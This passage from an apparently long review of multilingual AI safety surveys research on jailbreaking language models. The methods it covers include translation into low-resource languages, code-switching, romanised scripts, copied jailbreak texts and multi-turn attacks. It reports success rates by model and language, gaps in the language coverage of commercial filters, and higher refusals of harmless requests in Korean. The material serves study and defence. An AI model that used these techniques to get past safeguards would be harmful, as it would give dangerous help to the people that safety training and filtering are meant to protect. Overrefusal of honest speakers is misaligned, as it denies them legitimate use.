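| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

The gap that Yong and colleagues describe widened in absolute numbers, from 5 papers to 83. But the share of papers that covered another language hardly changed in the last two years, so it would be more accurate to say that the neglect of other languages persisted while the field grew. About half of the English-only papers never mentioned that they had studied English.

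Lucas and colleagues found a more lopsided result, with only 18 of 207 studies meaningfully evaluating low-resource languages. They searched only for publications in English, so they may have missed some relevant work, but they suspect their figure overstates the true coverage.

Research papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do. Yong and colleagues also looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better answer. Of the 24 with a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described multilingual safety training and testing. Some of the other companies may have done this work without reporting it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls multilingual safety an open frontier, but it relies on Yong and colleagues for this and doesn't include a new count.

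Yong and colleagues argue against leaving untested languages off a developer's list of supported languages. They warn that exempting a language from testing can create a blind spot where a model's safeguards are weakest. A model picks up languages from stray text in its training data, whether or not the developer meant to support them. Meta reported safety tests of Llama 3 in eight languages, and other developers then adapted the model for Indonesian, which was not among them.

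Yong and colleagues want developers to report a model's safety score in its worst language as well as its average across languages. They reanalysed an earlier study that scored models for harmlessness in ten languages, with 100 as the best score. Vicuna, an open model from 2023, averaged 69.3 but scored only 18.4 in Bengali. If its developers had dropped Bengali from the test, the average would have risen to 75.0 without the model becoming any safer. Yong and colleagues also want developers to disclose which languages had no safety training, so that speakers of those languages can decide whether to use the model.

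Researchers at the Canadian AI company Cohere make similar recommendations. In *Translating Safety*, Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024) call for safety work in many languages throughout a model's training, clear reporting of which languages a model covers, and data from annotators who know the relevant languages and cultures. They report that one kind of safety training cut harmful answers to adversarial requests by 78–89% in Aya 101, a model built for 101 languages, though it also somewhat lowered the general quality of its answers. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends that policymakers support multilingual datasets, transparency and research.

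### A proposal for the European Union

In *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024) turned these demands into a policy for the EU. They first tested five leading models of the time in the EU's 24 official languages. In each language, they sent every model 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that looked harmful. They translated the requests with Google Translate and used another model to classify the answers. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted harmful requests more often in languages with less text on the web. They found no such relationship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.1 405B.

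Automatic translation makes the results somewhat less certain. The researchers checked 19 harmful requests that models had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation.

Kanepajs and colleagues propose that the EU require developers of the most powerful models to report how well each model works in the 24 official languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in all languages. The jailbreak reports would cover more languages because a jailbreak in Quechua can be used from anywhere, including Brussels, where a model's poor performance in Quechua does little harm. There would be no minimum score at first because no authoritative test exists. They hope that publishing the results would be enough to push developers to compete, and that regulators could set standards later. They also want citizens' juries to consider which benefits and risks matter to the public,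 and states to support datasets and safety research.

By their count, English is the first language of 9.2 million people in the EU, about 2% of the total. A model limited to the high-resource languages would serve about 80% of people in their first language, but not the other 85 million or so. Many of them also speak a larger language, so they would lose convenience and quality more often than all access.

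Kanepajs and colleagues also suggest that failing to make models meet basic safety standards in every language could violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits discrimination on grounds of language. But they say the legal requirement to include all languages applies to state institutions, so it would more easily bind a government that adopted a chatbot than the company that made it.

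They knew of no developer that had entirely cut off a model's abilities in particular languages, though Google's Bard had come close in 2023, when it declined to answer in languages it did not yet support. Their objection also applies to some defences against translation attacks. Telling a model to "think in English", for example, can make it less useful in other languages.

### What equal protection would take

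Running the tests costs little. Kanepajs and colleagues paid $134.54 for 24,000 answers, or about $1.12 for each model in each language. At that rate, a developer could run the same test on one model in all 7,139 languages for about $8,000. Finding people who can translate the requests and judge the answers is harder, since automatic translation covers only a small share of these languages and is least reliable where speakers most need protection.

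People also mix languages and scripts. Yong and colleagues cite studies in which models that were safe in standard Arabic script gave harmful answers to Arabic written in Latin letters, as many people write it online. Other researchers got past safeguards by switching languages within a sentence. The world's languages form more than 25 million possible pairs, and Kanepajs and colleagues accept that this could make complete testing infeasible. So "test every language" can't be meant literally, but developers could test a broad sample, including mixtures, and use the results to judge whether safety training carries over to the rest. A language gate has to handle mixtures too, or it will turn away honest bilingual speakers while letting some attacks through.

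Some communities may not want developers to do safety training in their language. The training needs examples in that language, and Lucas and colleagues note that collecting them can be unethical without consent or a share in the benefits. They want communities to have a right to refuse, and cite the Māori organisation Te Hiku Media as a model for keeping control of language data. If a community refused, the developer might have to leave its language unsupported, which would be an access limit chosen by the speakers.

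Researchers disagree about how often safeguards already refuse harmless requests from honest speakers. Lucas and colleagues want developers to report these false refusals alongside attack success rates, because they can exclude people and push them towards less regulated systems. But their leading example is shaky, because they attribute it to GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, citing the same 2024 study both times. Kanepajs and colleagues found no evidence that any of the five models they tested refused harmless requests more often in languages with less text. They tested only official EU languages, so the problem may still exist in Hausa or Javanese. At present, the evidence that speakers of low-resource languages get more harmful answers is better than the evidence that they get more refusals.

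If developers publish safety scores for each language, attackers can use the same scores that alert Javanese speakers to a risk to choose which language to exploit. But the weakest language is a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standards, because there are at most 7,139 possibilities and testing each one takes very little effort. Software companies compromise by repairing a flaw before publishing it. The developer of a hosted model could do the same with the model's worst languages, provided that somebody outside the company sets the publication deadline.

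## Does an interface in one language keep other users out?

Someone who speaks only Turkish can use a browser to translate the sign-up page of a chatbot whose website is entirely in English. After that, the menus hardly matter, because people do nearly everything with a chatbot in the text box. If the restriction covers only the menus, as on OpenAI's developer platform, this person can type in Turkish immediately at no extra charge.

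A system that also rejects Turkish text takes more effort to use, because the user has to translate each request into English and each answer back. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) gives the price of Google's translation service as 2 US cents per 1,000 characters. Google Cloud's *Cloud Translation pricing* still lists that rate, as $20 per million characters, with the first 500,000 characters each month free. Translating a 500-character request and a 3,000-character answer costs 7 cents at that rate, and the free allowance covers 142 such exchanges a month. Chatbots can also translate, as can open models such as Meta's NLLB, which covered 200 languages by 2023.

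So the barrier amounts to some copying and pasting and an occasional mistranslation, which is enough to deter only casual users, harmful or honest.

### Why a model sold in one language works in many

In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) use the term "incidental multilingualism" to describe how models pick up languages from web text without anyone planning it. They examine which languages five leading models list as supported, and whether the models' behavior matches those lists.

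Researchers used 20 English wordings to ask each model for a list of the languages it supports. Some were direct questions, and one presented the request as part of a procurement exercise. The researchers then had the model write a sentence in every language it had named, and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies languages.

| Model | Languages in all 20 lists | Languages in at least one list | Of these, confirmed by GlotLID |
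|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 187 | 134 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 187 | 140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 9 | 18 | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 183 | 134 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 7 | 41 | 35 |

Llama 4's answers about which languages it supports ranged from English alone to 183 languages, depending on the question's wording. Mukherjee and colleagues say that no major provider publishes an official list of supported languages, but Meta lists twelve for Llama 4.

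The lists also understated what the models could do. Gemini never got beyond 18 languages, yet it correctly identified a sentence in Asturian, a small language of northern Spain that was not on its confirmed list. GPT-5.4 translated a sentence of Acehnese, spoken in Sumatra, and Claude translated one of Akan, from Ghana, though neither language was on the relevant model's confirmed list. The checker, GlotLID, may have caused some of these omissions. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on text whose language they already knew, it gave exactly the right code only 81.4% of the time.

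The next tests covered 203 languages. The models had to write a short story, hold a conversation with a language learner, translate to and from English, and write computer code from a description. Several prompts allowed the reply "unable to perform this task", but the models rarely gave it. They typically attempted more than 94% of the tasks and often more than 98%, although they got far fewer right.

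GPT-5.4, the best translator, scored 45.5 out of 100 into English and 35.4 out of English on a measure that compares a translation with a reference version. Good translations also score well below 100. Someone who uses such a model to get around an English-only rule may therefore get a better translation of their request than of the answer. In a separate test of longer writing in 141 languages, all five models did almost perfectly in the languages with the most text and differed clearly only in those with the least. Judging by Claude Fable 5.2's exam scores in Yoruba, newer models have probably closed some of this gap.

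Like Kanepajs and colleagues, Mukherjee and colleagues want developers to publish scores for each language. They also want a dated list of supported languages and a statement of when a model should decline. A model that can't reliably support a language should tell the user, then suggest a language it handles better or direct them to a person. They acknowledge that drawing the line is hard. A model that is excellent in Spanish and Portuguese may follow an instruction in Mirandese, a small language of Portugal, but write the language very badly. It is unclear whether that model should decline everything in Mirandese or only requests to write it.

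The proposal aims to protect users who would otherwise trust fluent nonsense. It makes good sense for that purpose but would do less against misuse. Users can persuade a model to respond in a language it was trained to decline, just as they can get around its other refusals, and the 20 wordings suggest that current models have no stable list. A developer that wants a firm rule needs separate software to enforce it.

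### How a language gate works, and where it errs

A language gate can only be as accurate as its language identifier. Identifiers commonly calculate which language makes a text's combination of short letter sequences most likely. A thorough gate checks both the requests and the model's answers, because a user can ask in English for a reply in Turkish.

Many language identifiers cannot report that a text is in none of the languages they cover. Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, tested four widely used identifiers, and all four always name exactly one language, so they label text in a language they don't cover as one they do. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, compared eight tools that cover from 24 to a little over 2,000 languages, so even the broadest leaves out most of the world's 7,139.

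An English-only gate fails when it mistakes another language for English, and this does happen. Confusing two foreign languages does no harm, because the gate should block both. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) collected web text in 109 languages and used an identifier to remove stray lines of English. They had to exempt Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona, because the tool mistook too many lines in those languages for English. Scottish Gaelic is one of the languages in which Yong, Menghini and Bach got harmful answers from GPT-4.

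Ortiz Suarez and colleagues then tested eight identifiers on their collection using the F1 score, which combines how much of a language's text a tool finds with how often its label is right. Average scores ranged from 44 to 79 out of 100, even when counting only the languages each tool covers. GlotLID scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on this web text. These averages give small and large languages equal weight, so a gate that only has to recognise English should do considerably better. Using a large language model instead doesn't help much. GPT-5 came close to GlotLID in 76 widely covered languages but trailed by about 20 points across 1,351.

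Several ordinary kinds of text cause trouble even in well-known languages.

The language of a short message can be hard to identify. The word "ja" exists in more than ten languages (*Are you speaking my languages?*, 2026), and a German sentence about phones may well contain "Download". Ortiz Suarez and colleagues discarded every line under ten characters because identifying its language wasn't a meaningful task. People often send chatbots messages this short, so a language gate has to let them through or use the rest of the conversation to decide.

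**Mixed languages.** Ojo and colleagues tested language identification tools on sentences that switch between two languages, such as Hindi and English. In the best result, one tool found both languages in 16% of Basque-Spanish sentences, but most scores were close to zero. The tools often found one of the two languages, with a strong bias towards dominant ones like English, so an English-only gate will probably admit much mixed text. This helps bilingual users, but it also leaves open a method that attackers have used.

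Tichý and Libovický rewrote Russian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian text in Latin letters. Three of the four language identification tools scored zero on all of it, and the fourth identified some of the Russian and Bulgarian. A gate then blocks or admits the request depending on which wrong label the tool assigns. Training on this kind of text helps. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) reports that identifiers trained this way reached between 82.2% and 90.5% accuracy on natural examples of South Asian languages in Latin letters.

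Some sentences are correct in both Czech and Slovak, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("it is a huge problem"). When Tichý and Libovický collected such sentences, one language-identification tool labeled 91% of them Czech and another labeled 62% of them Slovak. If a Slovak user typed these sentences, a filter that allowed only Czech would accept most of them with the first tool and reject most of them with the second.

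Invented and coded languages make this harder because a language identifier has no label for them and a filter may not decode them. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* acknowledges the second limitation in its own service.

A developer could avoid many of these errors by checking only the alphabet. *Are you speaking my languages?* suggests that looking for an unexpected script can be more practical than looking for an unexpected language. But 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages use the Latin alphabet, so an English-only service with this check would accept text in the other 21.

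The gate also blocks some people who follow the rule. If it recognises English correctly 99% of the time and receives a million English requests a day, it turns away 10,000 of them. The developer can reduce that number by loosening the gate, but more text in other languages will then get in.

### What commercial filters do with other languages

Companies that build a chatbot on somebody else's model often rent a filter to screen requests and answers. The documentation for three large services shows what happens when a request is in a language the filter doesn't cover.

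AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the filters "are ineffective with languages that aren't supported". The standard version of Guardrails screens for harmful content in about 80 languages and written forms, while the classic version does so only in English, French and Spanish. Even in the standard version, customers can block chosen topics in Zulu, but the harmful-content filter doesn't support Zulu, and neither filter supports Yoruba.

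Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages. Google tested the equivalent filters in its Model Armor service in nine languages, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Both companies say their filters can work in other languages, but with less predictable results.

None of these documents describes turning a request away because of its language. Until February 27, 2026, if a customer declared that a request was in one language and Model Armor detected another, the service skipped the request without screening it. It now evaluates the request in the declared language. Customers who want it to handle several languages must turn that feature on, and Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists it as unavailable to those who require their data to stay in Japan.

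The best practical argument for a language gate is that it can reject requests that the filter can't read and may let through. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. The gate should then accept only the languages the filter supports. A developer using the classic version of Amazon's filter would accept three languages, even if the model could handle many more, and Zulu-speaking customers would lose a service that mostly worked. Google's service takes a less drastic approach and translates requests that aren't in English before evaluating them. Those customers can then keep using the service, but the filter's accuracy depends on the quality of the translation.

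Even a filter that can read a language may apply its rules differently in that language. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani gave three filters the same written policy in English and in Farsi, and had them grade chatbots' answers to questions about asylum. The grades should have matched across the two versions. One filter, Glider, changed its grade by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which chatbot had written the answer. Another filter almost never changed its grade that much, but it was so lenient that this is weak evidence of consistency. Pakzad and Nissani ran the Glider test only once, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

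### Does a language barrier protect possible victims?

A developer might also restrict languages to protect people who never use the system. The argument is that foreign criminals would find it harder to defraud Icelanders if no model could write Icelandic. The concern is mostly phishing, in which a message that appears to come from a bank or colleague tricks the reader into handing over a password or money.

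People in the security industry say that the Japanese language once helped protect Japan from phishing but no longer does. Ryan Kalember of the security company Proofpoint says in The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten* that phishing in Japanese was rare for many years because hackers didn't know the language or its etiquette. Now they can ask a chatbot how a Japanese supplier would ask a school district to change its payment details. Nikkei Asia reports a similar opinion from a speaker named Manley.

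The Star's *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (2025) reports that Proofpoint counted 770 million scam emails worldwide in May 2025 and analysed 240 million of them, 81.4% of which targeted Japanese speakers. A Proofpoint employee in Japan credits generative AI with overcoming the language barrier.

This is weak evidence. Proofpoint sells protection against such emails, and its figures don't include a count of Japanese phishing from the years when it was supposedly rare. The timing doesn't fit well either. By Proofpoint's account, the worldwide volume began to rise sharply around February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared. It then stayed between 100 and 200 million emails a month until 2025, although Google's Bard had offered Japanese since May 2023.

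Much of the surge has a simpler explanation. eSecurity Planet's *Chinese Hackers Flood Japan with 580 Million Phishing Emails Using ‘CoGUI’ Kit* (2025) reports that criminals used a single phishing kit, a ready-made package for running these scams, to send more than 580 million emails to Japanese users between January and April 2025. The Sun Malaysia adds that most scams aimed at Japan used a Chinese-language tool. A gang that sends millions of copies of one message needs good Japanese only once, and it could hire someone to write it. Chatbots should matter more for the tailored fraud Kalember describes, where each victim gets a different message. Such messages are a tiny part of any count of emails, so the Japanese figures can't confirm or refute that claim.

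The argument may still well be right. Foreigners used to find it difficult to write convincing Japanese and now don't, and criminals have probably taken advantage of that. The same reasoning applies to Icelandic and Finnish. Testing it would require counts of phishing in each language before and after machines could write it well, and the statements about Japan can't replace those counts.

Even if the barrier was real, one developer couldn't restore it by removing a language from its own model, because a criminal can write the message in English and have another program translate it. In an example on Google Cloud's price list, translating 100 emails costs $6.20, which the monthly free allowance would cover. The barrier would return only if every good translation program and every capable model dropped the language. It may survive for now in the languages that models write worst, but speakers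 of those languages also get the least use out of the models.

Removing a language would also deprive its speakers of legitimate uses. An Icelander who receives a suspicious message could no longer paste it into the chatbot and ask whether it looks genuine. Researchers also use models' ability to write in a language to test defences. In *PhishLLM*, Meléndez, Ptaszynski and Masui used language models to write realistic phishing emails in Japanese and tested detection software on them, because most research on detecting such emails had dealt only with English.

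## Do safeguards trained in one language hold in others?

Restricting the languages an AI system accepts reduces misuse most when the rejected languages are much easier to exploit than the accepted ones, as they were in 2023. Researchers testing newer models have found that the safety gap between languages has almost closed for plain requests to the leading commercial models. The gap is still wide in many smaller open-weight models, and some jailbreaks still work far better outside English.

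### GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023, Yong and colleagues sent GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 520 harmful requests in English and twelve other languages. The requests came from AdvBench, a public test set. The researchers used Google Translate to put the requests into each language and the answers back into English, and they added no other trick. People graded each answer as harmful, as a refusal or as unclear, a label for nonsense and for answers that neither helped nor refused. These are the results for eight of the thirteen languages:

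| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |

An attacker can try several languages, so Yong and colleagues also counted a request as successful if it worked in any of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani). This combined success rate was 79%, compared with 11% for four high-resource languages (Mandarin Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi).

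We can use the combined rate to work out how much an attacker gained from each additional language. Suppose that success in one language was independent of success in the others. The chance that a request failed in all four low-resource languages would then be

0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840 = 0.160,

and the combined rate would be 84%. At the other extreme, if the other three languages worked only on requests that also worked in Zulu, the combined rate would be Zulu's 53%. The observed 79% is much closer to 84%, so each extra language was nearly a fresh attempt. This also means that repairing one language would have achieved little. Without Zulu, the same calculation still gives 66% for the remaining three.

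The 79% figure somewhat overstates the practical help an attacker got. An answer only had to engage with the request to count as harmful, and Yong and colleagues noticed that answers obtained by translation were less detailed than those obtained with a popular English jailbreak prompt.

Deng and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same year with MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated from English into nine languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. The model behind ChatGPT at the time gave harmful answers to 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. In both models, harmful answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

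The two studies conflict less than their figures of 79% and 10% suggest. They used the same version of GPT-4, and their results in Bengali, which both tested, were 13.3% and 12.7%. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues put it in a middle group and chose Zulu and Hmong as their low-resource languages. The 79% also counts an attack as successful if any of four attempts at a request works, whereas the 10% is an average over single attempts.

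### What a language gate would have stopped

By Yong and colleagues' figures, a gate that admitted only the four high-resource languages would have cut the combined rate from 79% to 11%. This is the best quantitative argument for restricting the languages a model accepts. However, a reduction that large depends on the gate recognising every language correctly, which real gates do not do.

Deng and colleagues provide the numbers for a second calculation, because they also counted a request as successful if it worked in any language they tried. They did this for plain requests and for requests combined with a popular jailbreak text from a public website.

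| Test | No gate | High-resource languages only | English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, GPT-4, plain requests | at least 79% | 11% | 1% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4, plain requests | 27% | 6% | 1% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4, with jailbreak text | 79% | 60% | 28% |
| Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT, with jailbreak text | 99% | 94% | 72% |

The figures for high-resource languages leave out English, which such a gate would also admit, so they are slightly too low.

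A language gate would have stopped most of the successful attacks that used plain translation, but it would have done much less against anyone willing to copy a text from a website. A gate that allowed only high-resource languages would have reduced that text's success rate against GPT-4 from 79% to 60%, and would hardly have changed the rate against ChatGPT. Yong and colleagues tried the same text in English on their own 520 requests, and it worked on 56% of them, so an English-only gate would not have stopped those attacks.

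Even in 2023, the fall from 79% to 11% applied only to attackers who knew a single technique, though these probably included many of the casual misusers.

### The same requests on newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated MultiJail on 13 more recent models and collected 81,900 answers in its ten languages. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 24.5% of requests in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones.

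Most of the models had hardly any gap. It was at most half a point for the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic (GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), three of which were very slightly safer in the low-resource languages. Lee and colleagues write that Google's frontier models were also within one point, but they list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Four open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2, Llama 4 and Qwen 3) were no less safe in the low-resource languages.

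Three models had much larger gaps: 17.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and 8.8 for Mistral Large 3. These account for the entire average difference. The other ten models were, on average, about 0.2 points safer in the low-resource languages.

The number of answers is exactly twice what one answer per request, language and model would give, so Lee and colleagues may have run both of MultiJail's conditions, with and without the jailbreak text. If they pooled the two, the result could understate the gap for plain requests, because Deng and colleagues found that language mattered less with the jailbreak text added. The result also may not extend to less widely spoken languages, since MultiJail's only low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers.

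Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested languages with less text online. Swahili makes up about 0.0095% of Common Crawl, Zulu 0.0011% and Xhosa 0.0007%. They translated MultiJail requests into these three languages and Afrikaans, kept the 47 with the best translations, and sent them to seven commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the requests in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Yong and colleagues had found their highest jailbreak success rate, 53%, in Zulu.

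A small gap remained, since English had the lowest rate for every model. The improvement is also smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with the 83.49% rate that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili in 2023, but that figure must come from the tests with the jailbreak text. For plain requests, the average across the three low-resource languages was only 14.9%.

Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have had no consistent safety gap between English and other languages for plain requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on 200 requests from HarmBench, another public test set, in ten languages. Sonnet 4 gave harmful answers to 12 requests (6.0%) in English, the same as in Swahili and more than in the other eight languages. In Bengali it gave three (1.5%). That difference did not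 recur on AdvBench's 520 requests, where Sonnet 4 gave two harmful answers in English, four in Bengali and eight in Swahili.

The open-weight models in the same study behaved much as GPT-4 had two years earlier. On HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 6% of requests in English and 54% in Bengali. Qwen2.5 14B did so for 2% of requests in English and 39.5% in Swahili. The larger Llama 3.1 70B was not much better, at 13.5% in English and 49.5% in Telugu.

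Translating harmful requests out of English makes some newer open models less safe and others safer, and the size of the effect also varies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that Olmo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to none of the HarmBench requests in English and to 13.7% after translation. Gemma did worse after translation on only one of two test sets, and Llama was most vulnerable in English. A developer who builds on an open model therefore can't infer its safety in Telugu from its English score, or from how translation affected another model.

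### Why Korean sometimes looks safer than English

Lee and colleagues' main study, which Scale AI carried out with Korea's AI Safety Institute, compared English with Korean in much more detail. Native Korean speakers translated 1,235 requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive military information. For each request, experts had written up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contained specific harmful details. Three models graded the answers using these questions, and each answer received a score from 0 to 100, with more dangerous details weighted more heavily.

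The 14 models scored about 10 points lower on average in Korean than in English. On requests with no local references, 12 of the 14 scored lower in Korean, including all four built by Korean companies. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop, 28 points, though it was one of the models with a substantial gap in the other direction on MultiJail.

The setting of a request also mattered, though less. When the translators replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones, scores fell by another 4 points on average. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave a detailed answer to a request about acquiring an untraceable gun in Dallas, but refused the same request when the city was Incheon.

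These results don't show that safety training works better in Korean. The requests were jailbreaks that people had refined by trying them repeatedly on American models, and wording that works well in English may lose its effect in translation. To test this, Lee and colleagues reduced each request to one or two plain sentences. The average difference between the languages then fell from 10 points to 0.9, and the models separated into groups:

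- The five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points.
- The five open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba complied more often in Korean, by an average of 6.0 points.
- The four Korean models were mixed. Two complied less often in Korean, and two hardly differed.

The open models appeared safer in Korean because the jailbreak translated poorly. An attacker who wrote new jailbreaks in Korean might well succeed. For the closed models, at least part of the difference remains, but some of it comes with more refusals for honest users. Models refused harmless requests more often in Korean, in some cases about twice as often as in English.

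### African languages

The studies that still find large gaps mostly concern African languages, and they vary a good deal in quality.

*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) reports the most striking fall in refusals. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. But each language had only 14 requests, so one answer changes a rate by seven points. The English requests were blunt questions, while those in the other languages asked for the same thing as folklore, historical drama or cultural documentation. Faruna found that such framing raised compliance in English too. The grading software also detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "can't help", so it could count a refusal written in Igala as compliance.

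A more careful study of a closely related model contradicts the result for Yoruba. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 400 requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Two native speakers of each language graded a 30% sample of the answers, recording separately whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request.

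| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Understood, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 72% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 28% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 8% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 92% | 12% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 8% | 28% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood almost all the Yoruba requests and was, if anything, slightly safer in Yoruba than in English. Faruna tested a newer version, so the safeguards could have become worse, but the difference in method is a more likely explanation.

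Even a commercial model can have weaker safeguards in some languages. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and its rate of harmful answers was more than twice as high in Yoruba. But it is a small, cheap model from 2024, and OpenAI's newer models do much better in other tests. Training a model on a language also doesn't guarantee that it will understand requests in that language or avoid harmful answers. Aya 101's training included Yoruba, but it understood few of the Yoruba requests, and it gave more harmful answers in English than any other model tested.

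*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in any of these studies and covers ten African languages, including Amharic and Zulu. The researchers generated requests about situations specific to each country, and native speakers checked them. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rated how safely each tested model responded, from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0.

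These scores are ratings, not attack success rates, and the highest-scoring model comes from the same company as the grader, which may have raised its score. Still, the scores fit the other results. The gap is small in a recent commercial model and very large in an old eight-billion-parameter open-weight model that developers can still download and use.

### When a model does not understand the request

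Qwen3 32B had the lowest attack success rate in Yoruba of any model in Anyanwu and colleagues' study, apparently only because it couldn't read the language. It understood 8% of the Yoruba requests, refused 1%, and gave harmful answers to 1%. In Nigerian Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the requests and gave harmful answers to 28%, about twice its English rate.

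GPT-4 refused 5% of Yong and colleagues' requests in Hmong, and two thirds of its answers were unclear, often because it identified the language or translated the request instead of answering. Among the clear answers, 86% were harmful in Hmong, compared with 76% in Zulu. By this measure, Hmong rather than Zulu was the least protected language.

Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, separates the two kinds of failure especially clearly. Dahir sent 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali to four small open-weight models:

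| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Harmful, English | Harmful, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |

Refusals fell sharply in every model, but the total number of harmful answers rose only from 21 to 30. Dahir read those 30 and found that only nine were coherent passages mostly in Somali, all of them from Gemma. Gemma also gave helpful answers to 32% of 50 harmless requests in Somali, while the other models did so for 2% or less. This suggests that the models that failed to refuse harmful requests were mostly unable to give useful answers in Somali at all.

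An attack fails if the model's answer is incoherent, but that failure is poor evidence of safety because the protection disappears as the model learns the language. Claude Fable 5.2's exam scores in Yoruba suggest that the leading models already know some low-resource languages well enough to answer coherently.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) examines PALO and PARROT, two models that accept images as well as text. Attacks succeeded less often in several low-resource languages than in English, but the models did not refuse more often in those languages. The paper calls this effect "robustness-by-failure". Harmful requests written inside an image also worked much better in English than in other scripts, probably because the models had trouble reading those scripts.

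It is hard to judge whether a model has understood a request. Anyanwu and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini understood 72% of the requests in Yoruba but only 50% in English, which can't be right. It refused nearly half of the English requests, so the graders may have counted short refusals as failures to understand. They evidently didn't do this for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English requests but was graded as understanding 98% of them.

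### How much translation matters

If poor translation protects a model, better translation should remove that protection. Marx and Dunaiski tested this with jailbreaks spread over several messages. They sent seven models machine-translated versions of conversations that had worked in English. Native speakers then corrected the opening message and continued the conversations with three of the models, adapting to the answers.

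| Language | Machine translation | Native speakers | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afrikaans | 69% | 89% | +20 |
| Xhosa | 46% | 58% | +12 |
| Zulu | 49% | 62% | +13 |
| Swahili | 62% | 63% | +1 |
| English (no translation) | 73% | 88% | +15 |

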